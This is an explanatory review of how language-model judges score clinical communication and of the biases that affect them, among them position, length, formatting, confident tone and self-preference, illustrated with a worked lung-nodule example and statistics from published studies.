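# Bias in language-model text and its effect on automated scoring of clinical communication

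## How language models score clinical conversations

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write responses to prompts. Hospitals, medical schools and AI developers now use LLMs to score clinical communication, that is, how well a clinician, student or chatbot talks to a patient. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and the model a judge. The judge reads a text, applies written criteria (the rubric) and returns a score, often with reasons. This takes seconds, while a trained person needs minutes or hours.

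Models also write many of the texts being scored, and their replies tend to differ from clinicians' replies in length, warmth and vocabulary. A judge whose scores depend on these traits, whether or not they help the patient, can distort a comparison between models and clinicians.

### What judges score

Much of the material comes from patient portals, the secure websites and apps through which patients write to their clinic. At Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, patients sent family practice clinics 2.2 million requests for medical advice between 2018 and 2023, according to *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages* (Shetty, Gregor and colleagues, 2026). Some hospitals have a model draft the answer, which a clinician then edits. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counted 35 studies of such drafts, and in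 the live pilots nearly every draft needed editing before a clinician could send it. The source of a reply can therefore be a clinician, a model, or a clinician editing a model's draft.

Language-model judges also score transcripts of real visits and chatbot answers produced without a clinician. In medical schools, they score students who interview actors trained to play patients. Students meet these actors at a series of stations lasting about 15 minutes each, and trained evaluators then grade the video recordings by hand. *Physical Examination Identification in Medical Education Videos* describes this manual grading as a bottleneck for schools with growing classes. Software can also play the patient. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 92 students in Beijing interview a virtual patient by voice.

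### Why human rating is slow

*Evaluating the Pediatric Behavior Guidance of Students Based on Actual Clinical Transcripts* (Dhillon, Lee and Hu, 2026) used recordings of dental students treating children. The videos averaged 73 minutes. Rating a transcript instead took 12 minutes on average, but someone had to transcribe the visit first. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of language-model judges in healthcare, describes a project in which clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements from hospital summaries against patients' records, or about seven minutes per statement. In another project in the review, physicians took about 10 minutes to rate one summary of a patient's record, while a judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini took 22 seconds.

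Studies that rely on people to code or rate messages therefore stay small. Shetty and colleagues hand-coded 1,100 of their 2.2 million patient messages. Two coders spent ten rounds on the first 500, revising their definitions as they went. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages, and their ratings varied.

The other weakness of human rating is that scores vary from one rater to another. Ten faculty members scored the students in Beijing on a 100-point scale after a short briefing, and their median scores ranged from about 87 for one rater to 95 for others. Gao and colleagues estimate that differences in raters' severity account for 37% of the variation in faculty scores left unexplained by the judge's score and the clinical case, and for 52% in the communication part of the score. Researchers still check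 a judge against human scores, usually from clinicians or trained raters, although these scores are noisy, especially for communication.

### What a judge receives and returns

In the simplest arrangement, the model receives instructions, a rubric and the text. In *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro the transcripts of 12 student interviews about chest pain. One rubric listed 55 pieces of information the student should have asked for, and another listed 19 things the student should have told the patient. Each model marked every item as present or absent and then wrote feedback for the student.

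Other judges assign points. DeepSeek-V3, the judge in Beijing, awarded up to 50 points for information gathering, based on about 40 checklist items, and up to 50 for communication, based on ten criteria such as summarizing and humanistic care. Gao and colleagues had tuned its prompt on 45 interviews from an earlier year and froze it before the study began. A judge can also choose the better of two replies, or compare a reply with a reference text. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge to search a model's whole draft for the passage that matches one sentence from a clinician's reply. It returns either that passage or no match. Adding up the results gives an estimate of how much the clinician would have to add and delete.

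Most of these judges receive only text. A transcript omits tone of voice, gesture and facial expression, so Dhillon and colleagues removed the non-verbal items from their rating scale, which cut its maximum from 20 points to 15. A person's scores from the transcripts still agreed well with the earlier scores from video. This agreement supports using transcripts when a scale mostly concerns what the student said to the child, but it is weaker evidence for using them to score warmth, which a listener hears partly in the voice. Portal messages avoid this problem because the patient also receives only the text.

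### An example: the 6 mm nodule

One invented case will serve throughout. A patient writes through the portal that a scan has found a 6 mm nodule in the lung, and asks whether it is cancer. A clinician answers in about 30 words: "Most nodules this size are not cancer. Yours is 6 mm, so we will repeat the CT in 6 to 12 months. Call me if you cough up blood or lose weight." A model answers the same message in about 150:

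> An unexpected finding on a scan can be worrying, and it is natural to feel anxious. A pulmonary nodule is a small spot of tissue in the lung. Nodules are very common and often come from old infections or scars. Most small ones are benign. Yours is small, at 6 mm, and the chance that it is cancer is low, although a scan alone cannot rule cancer out completely. Your care team may recommend a follow-up CT scan to check whether the nodule changes. The timing depends on your age, smoking history and other risk factors. We'd like you to contact us if you notice a new cough, chest pain or unexplained weight loss. We are here to support you.

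The contrast in the example is sharper than average but plausible. The real portal replies in one of Seegmiller and colleagues' datasets averaged 55 words and varied widely. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about medication, and found a median length of 77 words for the physicians and 186 for ChatGPT. Clinicians can also be much blunter than the one in the example. Shetty and colleagues quote a patient who described months of unbearable pain and asked about an MRI result; the whole answer was "Come in for an appointment in person. Please call to schedule."

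Which of the two nodule replies is better depends on the rubric. The model's longer reply acknowledges the patient's fear and explains what a nodule is, but says only that the care team "may recommend" a scan. The clinician's shorter reply gives a definite plan. A rubric that rewards explanation will favour the model, and one that rewards a definite next step will favour the clinician. Neither result is a fault in the judge unless its score differs from what careful human raters would have given using the same rubric.

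### Random error, leniency and bias

A judge can depart from the reference ratings in several ways, and they do unequal damage. It helps to write the score of a single reply as a sum:

score = quality + *b* + *e*

Here quality is the score that careful reference raters would agree on, *b* is a systematic error and *e* is a random one. Random error changes from one run to the next. Dhillon and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, from 2024 and 2025, the same prompt and transcript three times. GPT-4o returned the same score in all three runs for only 7 of 40 visits, and o4-mini-high for only 4. The gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 1.7 points for GPT-4o and 2.9 for o4-mini-high, on a 15-point scale. Random error matters a lot for a student who receives a single score, but much less for an average over many replies, because the errors partly cancel. Quadrupling the number of replies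 halves the random error in the average.

Systematic error does not cancel. Its mildest form is leniency, a tendency to score everyone higher than the reference raters do. In the same study the human rater's average was 8.9 points, GPT-4o's was 10.1 and o4-mini-high's was 9.3. When an evaluation compares two sources, A and B, the difference between their average scores is

true difference + (*b* for A − *b* for B) + what remains of the random error

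If the judge is equally lenient to both sources, the two *b* terms cancel and the comparison remains valid. If *b* is larger for one source, the difference stays in the result, and adding more replies does not remove it but makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Some invented averages on a five-point scale show the effect.

| Source | Reference raters | Judge adds 0.5 to everyone | Judge adds 0.5 to the model only |
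|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Clinician editing a model's draft | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Model | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The uniform bonus leaves the ranking unchanged, but the bonus for one source moves the model from last place to first. Even uniform leniency can matter when scores are compared with a pass mark. If a hospital set the mark at 4, all three sources would fail with the reference raters and pass with the lenient judge. Leniency can also become uneven near the top of a scale, where there is no room for a full bonus and the best replies gain least. Scores do cluster there. In Beijing, the median was 93 out of 100 from the judge and 94 from the faculty.

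A judge can favour one source without knowing who wrote each reply, if it rewards some feature beyond its worth and that source's replies have more of it. A judge that over-rewards long answers (length bias) raises the score of the 150-word nodule reply but not the 30-word one. Other judges favour a reply because of its place in the prompt (position bias) or because it resembles their own writing (self-preference bias). Hiding the author's name is a weak defence, because the style still reveals the author. The three human evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, one of them a beginner, recognized the chatbot's answers in 209 of 210 attempts.

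### The basic statistics

Researchers describe how well a judge matches its reference ratings with a handful of numbers. The plainest is the agreement rate, the share of items to which judge and human give the same label. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, and Cohen's kappa removes it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their usual proportion of each label but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. If a judge and an expert agree on 80% of items and would agree on 51% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.59. Nolan and Burke calculated kappa by pooling all 660 present-or-absent marks for history-taking (55 items for each of 12 students) and counting how often two raters matched.

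For scores on a scale, correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. A judge that adds half a point to every score can still have a perfect correlation, so correlation does not detect leniency. The absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation does fall when one rater scores consistently higher than another.

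When a judge marks replies as pass or fail, sensitivity is the share of replies that should pass that it passes, and specificity is the share of replies that should fail that it fails. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Specificity usually matters more for patient safety, because a judge with low specificity passes many of the bad replies.

### What published studies report

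*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest count of this work. This scoping review of studies published between January 2023 and February 2026 includes 134 studies: 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Only 22 concern medical communication, of which 17 deal with patients and 5 with training professionals. Studies of mental health support, which often also score empathy, are in a separate category.

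OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 studies, or 67%. The most common judge was GPT-4o, released in 2024, so the results describe models that newer ones have since surpassed. Nearly every study used the prompt to shape how its judge scored. Only 8 used what the reviewers call calibration, steps to reduce predictable bias such as showing two replies in both orders or testing whether the judge favours longer answers. Other studies may have taken such steps without reporting them, but readers cannot assume that they did.

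The reviewers also collected the figures for agreement with human experts, where studies gave them in comparable form.

| Statistic | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

These high medians do not carry over to empathy or tone, because many of the tasks behind them have little to do with either. The highest agreement rate comes from judges that scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines, and the highest kappa from a judge of medical image quality. For counselling, Li and colleagues report an agreement rate of 0.73 in one study and a correlation of 0.48 for GPT-4o in another. They find that low correlations are concentrated in open-ended counselling and complex clinical text. Exceptions include a correlation of 0.94 for DeepSeek-R1 on one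 part of a psychosocial safety rubric. Agreement also depends on the reference used. In one study, the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

Comparisons within a single study are more informative, because the judge and the raters stay the same while what they score changes. In the Beijing study, the intraclass correlation between judge and faculty was 0.54 for information gathering and 0.29 for communication. Part of that gap may come from the faculty, who differed most among themselves on communication and gave nearly everyone a high mark for it. Nolan and Burke found a kappa of 0.89 between each model and the physician for history-taking, compared with 0.62 and 0.64 for the items on assessment, plan and counselling. Their study covered 12 interviews and one physician, and only three items concerned communication and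 closing, so it is better evidence about clinical reasoning than about tone. The widest gap is in a study summarized by Genovese and colleagues, in which five open models judged answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched the experts' label 98% of the time on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, but 49% of the time on empathy, which was rated on a scale of at most three levels.

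High agreement with the reference raters, even on the right task, does not establish that a judge compares sources accurately. Suppose a judge passes or fails 100 replies from clinicians and 100 from a model, and agrees with the raters on 83% of them, making 34 errors. If the errors are split evenly between the two sources, and between wrong passes and wrong fails, the two pass rates hardly change. If all 34 are model replies that the judge wrongly passed, agreement is still 83%, but the model's pass rate is 34 percentage points too high.

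## Choosing a scoring format

Before scoring, an evaluator has to decide what task to give the judge. Li and colleagues describe several tasks used in healthcare studies, including comparing two texts, scoring one text against a rubric, and assigning a label such as correct or incorrect. Each format is more prone to some biases than others, so the same judge can favour the clinician in one format and the model in another.

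### The three formats

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads the patient's message and two replies, labelled A and B, and picks the better one or, if the prompt allows it, declares a tie. This format doesn't require definitions of what a 3 or a 4 means, and the judge can register differences too small to change a rating. But the verdict is only relative, so one of the nodule replies could be preferred even if both were unsafe. Comparing a clinician, a model and a clinician editing a model's draft also takes three comparisons per message, and the results can contradict each other. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that one Llama 3 judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 8% of samples, and that a smaller one did so in 11%. Pairwise comparison is also prone to position bias, and it lets small differences in style decide close cases.

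In direct rating, the judge reads one reply and gives it a number, say from 1 to 5 for clarity. An evaluator can then apply a pass mark, or add a fourth source later without rerunning the other three. Position bias between replies cannot arise because the prompt contains only one reply. However, a judge may be lenient or give nearly everything the same high number, so both nodule replies receive a 4 and the evaluator learns little. Some evaluators attach a description, called an anchor, to each point on the scale. The student examination in *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026) used "clearly insufficient" for 1, "meets basic expectations" for 3 and "excellent" for 5, with further descriptions for each skill.

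Checklist scoring breaks the rubric into yes-or-no questions. In *MedQA-CS* (2024), a test of models' clinical skills, the judge's instructions are to compare a student's question with a list of expected questions, mark it true if it is "consistent or mostly consistent" with one of them, and give a reason. A checklist for the nodule replies might look like this.

| Item | Clinician's reply | Model's reply |
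|---|---|---|
| Says how likely cancer is | Yes | Yes |
| Explains what a nodule is | No | Yes |
| Acknowledges the patient's worry | No | Yes |
| Gives a definite next step with a time frame | Yes | No |
| Lists symptoms to report | Yes | Yes |

When every checklist item counts equally, the model's reply beats the clinician's by four points to three. If the next step counts double, the replies tie, and if it counts triple, the clinician's reply wins. A checklist lets readers see exactly where the result came from and argue with it.

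A checklist's risks are easy to infer, but measurements of them are harder to find. A checklist rewards mentioning an item more than handling it well. Longer replies have more chances to touch each item, so length can earn points even when the judge has no bias toward long replies. Loosely worded items also allow lenient scoring. In the model's reply, the care team "may recommend a follow-up CT scan", and a lenient judge might accept that as a next step. An evaluator can limit this by writing down what counts as a yes for each item and requiring the judge to quote the words that earn it.

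### Position bias and split verdicts

The terms position bias and verbosity bias come from Zheng and colleagues (2023), who described both in judges of chat assistants. To see how position bias affects a result, suppose a clinician and a model each answer the same 100 messages. The judge decides 60 pairs on content, 30 for each source, and picks whichever reply comes first in the other 40. If the clinician's reply always comes first, the clinician wins by 70 to 30. Shuffling the order brings the totals back to about 50 each, but 40 of the verdicts still depend only on order, and nobody can tell which ones. Judging every pair in both orders identifies them, because their winner changes when the replies swap places.

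The evaluator then needs a rule for split verdicts. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) kept a verdict if both orders agreed and otherwise recorded a tie. The simplest way to count a tie is as half a win for each source. Discarding ties can exaggerate a small lead. If the model wins 20 pairs, the clinician wins 10 and 70 are split, the model's win rate is 67% without the ties and 55% with them. It is best to fix the rule before judging starts and to report the share of split verdicts with the result. A large share means either that the judge is sensitive to order or that the replies are close in quality.

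Position bias has shrunk in many recent models. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of 439 pairs of answers and counted how many verdicts changed, then subtracted the number that changed when they resent the same prompt. By this measure, the two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, changed 37% and 21% of their verdicts. Five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, changed at most 6%.

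A recently released model can still favor one position, however. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 judges in March and April 2026 on MT-Bench, a widely used set of general questions with human verdicts. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins differed from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which means one position won about 69% of Qwen's verdicts. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had a gap of 8.3 points, compared with 4.5 for the older GPT-4o.

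The result also depends on the test material. Soumik showed five judges two identical replies, for which a tie is the obvious answer, and found almost no position bias in any of them. One of those judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, deviated by 12.5 points in the audit by Norman and colleagues, which used replies that differed, as real ones do. The audit is therefore probably the better guide for comparing clinicians with models.

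Telling the judge to ignore the order is not enough to prevent position bias. Every prompt in Lukassen and colleagues' study included this instruction, yet all eight typed decision models they tested showed the bias. These models are a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They are attractive for large evaluations because the typical 2026 language-model judge cost 37 times as much per verdict. With such a model, the evaluator can average the probabilities from the two orders, which necessarily cancels the effect of position.

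### Length, headings and confident tone

Some of the extra length in the model's nodule reply is content, such as the explanation of what a nodule is, and a judge should reward it. To isolate length bias, Soumik had judges compare short answers with padded versions that were about 2.8 times as long but should have tied. Scores could range from −1, if a judge always chose the shorter answer, to +1, if it always chose the longer one.

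| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for formatted text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So they could recognize missing content, but three of them also rewarded padding.

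Norman and colleagues' result is much more reassuring. Across their 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded 0.011. It was 0.0025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which clearly favored padding in Soumik's test. The two studies measured different things. In ordinary pairs, differences in quality may decide most verdicts and leave length little influence. In Soumik's pairs the content was equal, so length had more chance to affect the verdict. A comparison between a good clinician and a good model may be closer to Soumik's test. Norman and colleagues also warn against extending their result beyond the single pairwise rubric they used.

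The newest judges may instead be biased against length. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five of their 2026 models became less likely to choose it, despite a prompt to disregard length. GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. A judge that penalizes length could mark down the model's explanations and reassurance as filler, even when the patient needs them. Testers can miss this bias if they pad only the worse answer, because a judge that penalizes padding will then look accurate, so they need to pad the better answer too.

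The last column of the table concerns formatting. Soumik gave judges the same content as plain prose and as markdown, which marks headings, bold type and bullet points. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version. On 30 of these pairs, two human readers chose the formatted text 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Part of the preference may therefore be legitimate, since some readers find headings helpful, but most judges favored formatting too strongly. When a model writes in bullet points and a clinician types plain sentences, an evaluator can first convert both replies to the format the patient will see, then give them to the judge.

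Polish can also raise a reply's score on other criteria, an error known as a halo effect. For example, a neatly laid-out reply gets a higher mark for accuracy. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends a separate judge call for each criterion, so that the score for tone cannot affect the score for facts.

Confident tone is the most problematic of these features in medicine, where hedging is often correct. Tripathi and colleagues tested its effect on four open models from 2024, used as judges. They took pairs of answers in which the judge already preferred one, and had a model rewrite the other to sound more authoritative without changing the facts. In pairwise comparison, the rewrite reversed the preference 36% of the time, and wordier or more flattering rewrites did so about as often. In the nodule case, the model's remark that a scan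 alone "cannot rule cancer out completely" is true and useful. A judge that rewards confidence would mark the model down for it, and this error would favour the clinician.

### Does direct rating resist these biases?

Tripathi and colleagues tested the same rewrites with direct rating on a scale from 1 to 7. Averaged over the three kinds of rewrite, preferences flipped in about 35% of cases under pairwise comparison and 9% under rating. Their explanation is that putting two replies side by side magnifies small differences. Suppose the two nodule replies deserve the same score, 4 out of 5, but the judge favors the polished one by 0.2 of a point. On a whole-number scale, both will probably get a 4. In a pairwise comparison, the polished reply wins, so over 100 such pairs a preference of 0.2 of a point becomes a score of 100 to 0.

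The judges rarely declared ties, which supports this account. When Tripathi and colleagues supplied pairs of answers that followed instructions equally well, the four judges gave both answers the same rating in 85% to 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons.

A coarse rating scale hides real differences between answers as well as spurious ones, which makes the gap between scoring formats harder to interpret. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 pairs of good answers. Average ratings within a pair differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 of a point out of 10, yet the judges regularly picked a winner. Yagubyan treats these verdicts as false certainty, but some could be correct, reflecting differences the rating scale was too coarse to show. The study has no human verdicts on the same pairs, so it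 cannot distinguish false certainty from correct judgment.

The main evidence that strong judges resist bias also comes from direct rating. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one in Beijing, took 50 general questions with good answers and made 11 altered versions of each answer. For example, one version was padded, another cited an irrelevant or false authority, and another appealed to popular opinion. Six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the answers from 1 to 10. Almost every kind of alteration lowered the average score, which should have risen if the judges simply fell for such tricks. With GPT-4o as judge, the average fell from 9.12 to 8.78 with padding and to 3.94 with the irrelevant or false authority.

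This result warrants caution. The team had chosen the original answers because GPT-4o scored them highly. An answer that starts at 9.12 can lose eight points but gain less than one, so the experiment could detect penalties much more easily than undeserved rewards. The largest drops are also hard to reconcile with the procedure, because the team kept an altered answer only after GPT-4o had given it at least 9.

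Even taken at face value, the finding is compatible with Tripathi and colleagues' 35%, because the two studies used different formats, judges and alterations. Tripathi and colleagues' judges were open models from 2024, some of them very small, while Gao, Chen and colleagues included leading commercial models from 2025. A judge is right to mark down a false reference or a factual error, since both are real defects. Gao, Chen and colleagues' 11 alterations did not include confident phrasing, which was the most effective rewrite for the larger of Tripathi and colleagues' judges in one of their tests.

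Lukassen and colleagues' results suggest that the age of the model explains part of the difference, because the reaction to padding reversed between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 2026 models even though both made pairwise comparisons. The newer models were not steadier on every feature. Emotional tone and invented citations swayed the 2026 judges as much as the older ones, mostly by turning them against the better answer. The emotional versions were cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, unlike a clinician's warmth, and the questions were mathematics and science questions with correct answers. To separate the effect of format from that of the model, an experiment would need to give the same edited replies to the same current judges in both formats, preferably using patient messages.

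### Leniency and bunching at the top

Direct rating has its own weakness, which is that a model may mark leniently by default. Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, where GPT-3.5 Turbo played the patient or parent, the student doctor, and an examiner called ExaminerGPT in four paediatric scenarios. With no instruction on marking style, ExaminerGPT graded very leniently, so the team told it to be strict. Three paediatric consultants then graded the same conversations.

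| Scenario | Consultants' grades | ExaminerGPT, told to be strict |
|---|---|---|
| MMR vaccine | Very good pass, very good pass, clear pass | Clear pass |
| Meningitis | Borderline, borderline, clear fail | Borderline |
| Self-harm | Clear pass, borderline, clear fail | Clear fail |
| Heart murmur | Clear pass, clear pass, clear pass | Borderline |

ExaminerGPT's overall grade was now below the consultants' median in three scenarios and equal to it in the fourth. Saggar and colleagues still found it too generous on some individual marking criteria. One word in a prompt had changed the grades considerably without matching them to the consultants'. The study covered only four conversations, the same model played both student and examiner, which may have introduced self-preference, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is now several generations old. Even so, strictness can be adjusted, and an evaluator can find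 the right level only by comparing the judge's scores with reference ratings.

More recent judge models also give scores near the top of the scale. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate answers to MT-Bench questions from 1 to 10, and the average score was 9.58. With scores this close to the maximum, small changes can decide which model ranks higher. When Ayyagari repeated the ratings, the higher-scoring of two models changed in 5.4% of comparisons on the opening questions. Average scores also differed by about two points depending on the judge, so a pass mark of 8 is stricter with some judges than with others.

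A detailed rubric helps somewhat. In Gao, Chen and colleagues' study, replacing a one-line request for a score with explicit criteria and step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's average in all 15 comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.0 points. The same change hardly affected JudgeLM, a smaller model trained specifically for judging. Lower scores leave room at the top of the scale for a very good reply to stand out, though they are not necessarily better.

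Judges can also be lenient when they score yes or no, and this leniency is easy to miss. According to the Google guidance that Lagonsin describes, a lenient judge looks accurate when most of the test items are good. If 90 of 100 replies deserve to pass and the judge passes all 100, it agrees with the experts 90% of the time but catches none of the 10 bad replies, a failure that shows in its kappa of 0.

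### How far repeated runs disagree

When Dhillon and colleagues scored dental transcripts three times, the ratings varied between runs. Pairwise verdicts vary too. Yagubyan had each judge compare each of the 29 pairs 50 times and measured the flip rate, the share of runs that departed from the majority verdict. The flip rate averaged 13.6% but differed widely between easy and hard cases. The median pair flipped in only 4% to 6% of runs, while eight pairs per judge flipped in more than 20%, and one flipped in 56%. Yagubyan had chosen answers of similar quality, which makes flips more likely, and shuffled their order between runs, so some of the flips may be due to position bias rather than chance.

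Most services let the user set a model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. In Yagubyan's tests, setting it to zero reduced flip rates to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Ayyagari tested four larger judges at temperature zero, with the model version held fixed, and ran everything ten times. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one set of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. These changes probably come from how cloud services batch and route requests, which users cannot control.

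In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found much larger disagreement across three runs of each of three open models, with random sampling left on. On MT-Bench comparisons, the most consistent model, Qwen3 32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. When the models rated summaries from 1 to 5, all three were least consistent on fluency, which suggests they may also score tone inconsistently. A simple yes-or-no question did not guarantee consistency either. When the models judged whether a summary contradicted its source, their agreement with themselves ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle several runs at once.

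Haldar and Hockenmaier also found that removing randomness from the judges' output did not make them more accurate on those yes-or-no questions. Qwen3 matched the human labels 79.2% of the time with randomness off, 79.4% in an average single run with it on, and 80.6% when the researchers took the majority answer from three runs. The other two models showed the same pattern.

The number of runs needed depends on how the flips are distributed across pairs. If every pair flipped independently at 13.6%, a majority of three runs would match the long-run verdict about 95% of the time. Yagubyan needed 11 runs to reach 95%, because the flips cluster in close pairs. For the hardest half of the pairs, 15 runs reached 90% and even 50 fell short of 95%. It therefore makes sense to run every pair a few times, then do more runs on pairs whose verdicts differ. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. If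 a pair's verdicts are still evenly split after many runs, it is fair to report the pair as too close to call.

Average scores need fewer repeated runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models at the top of Ayyagari's rankings in all ten runs, although many adjacent models were too close to separate. That uncertainty came mainly from the limited number of questions, so a hospital comparing two sources will usually gain more from adding patient messages than from adding runs. The noisier Claude Sonnet judges are an exception because they reshuffled even their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs.

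Repetition does not correct two further sources of error, prompt wording and bias. When Yagubyan rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, so the wording should stay fixed throughout an evaluation. Bias persists because a judge can make the same error each time. Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the strongest position bias in Norman and colleagues' audit, was also the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself.

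### Matching the format to the question

Pairwise comparison is suited to deciding which of two sources would serve patients better, direct rating to applying a pass mark, and a checklist to confirming that a reply contains required content. An evaluation can combine these formats. The examination in *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* scored empathy both as a checklist item and as part of a 1-to-5 communication rating. If a student earns the checklist item but gets a low communication rating, a person should read the transcript.

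| Format | Main risk | First safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Position or style decides close verdicts | Run both orders and record split verdicts as ties |
| Direct rating | Leniency, with scores bunched at the top | Describe each point on the scale and compare scores with reference ratings |
| Checklist scoring | Credit for mentioning an item, which favours longer replies | Define what counts as a yes and require a quotation |

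## Choosing the judge model

The most convenient judge model is often a poor choice. A hospital that already pays for a model to draft portal replies can easily use the same model to score them. If the judge or a closely related model wrote the 150-word nodule reply, self-preference bias would raise that reply's score but not the score of the clinician's reply.

### Why a judge may favour its own text

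One explanation is recognition. Each model has habits of phrasing and layout, and a judge may respond to its own.

A judge model could also favor its own writing without recognizing it, simply because the text is familiar. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, based on the probability the model assigns to each word. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that judges favor text with lower perplexity. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, so this preference would benefit its own writing and that of similar models.

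The judge may also share the writer's mistakes. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a 6 mm nodule never needs a second scan. It leaves the scan out of its reply, and when it later judges the reply, it finds nothing missing. A reader commenting on the forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* argues that a judge in effect answers the question again and compares its answer with the reply, and that two attempts by the same model tend to agree. The Decoder reports that researchers using CAPA, a measure of overlapping errors, found that judges tend to favour models whose errors resemble their own.

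These explanations need different remedies. Rewording a reply might hide its style from the judge, but would not supply the missing scan.

A judge may also prefer its own replies because they are better. If a judge picks its own replies over clinicians' in 70 of 100 pairs, and careful human raters also pick the judge's replies in 70, the preference is justified. If the raters pick them in only 55, the judge's 15 extra picks are unjustified.

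Without human ratings, researchers can look for pairs of answers of equal quality, where a fair judge should not favour its own answer. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5 model and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers to 100 questions on a ten-point scale, and kept pairs whose scores differed by at most a quarter of a point. They counted how often each model chose its own answer, then subtracted a baseline from comparisons that left its own answers out. To check the method, three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality. On these deliberately difficult cases, the experts and the method agreed about 80% of the time on whether a pair was equal.

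Across 20 models, the more capable ones did not show less self-preference, and sometimes showed more. An evaluator therefore cannot avoid the problem by choosing the most capable model as the judge.

### Measuring self-preference with yes-or-no criteria

The most relevant measurements for health come from *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). The study used HealthBench, a test with 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 yes-or-no criteria for the chatbot's answers. Twelve models each wrote answers and judged the answers from all twelve.

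Their measure starts from the criteria that an answer truly fails. For a judge J and a writer G, the rate of undeserved passes is

*w*(J, G) = criteria J wrongly passes for G / criteria G truly fails

The self-preference ratio compares this rate for the judge's own answers with its average for unrelated models:

ratio = *w*(J, J) / average of *w*(J, G) over all unrelated G

The average leaves out models from the judge's own family, such as smaller versions of the same model. Some invented counts show the calculation.

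| Writer | Criteria truly failed | Wrongly passed by the judge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Unrelated model X | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| Unrelated model Y | 400 | 32 | 8% |

The average for the unrelated models is 10%, so the ratio is 15 / 10, or 1.5, meaning the judge is 1.5 times as likely to wrongly pass a failure when the failure is its own. A judge that wrongly passed 15% of failures for every writer would have a ratio of 1, so the ratio separates self-preference from general leniency.

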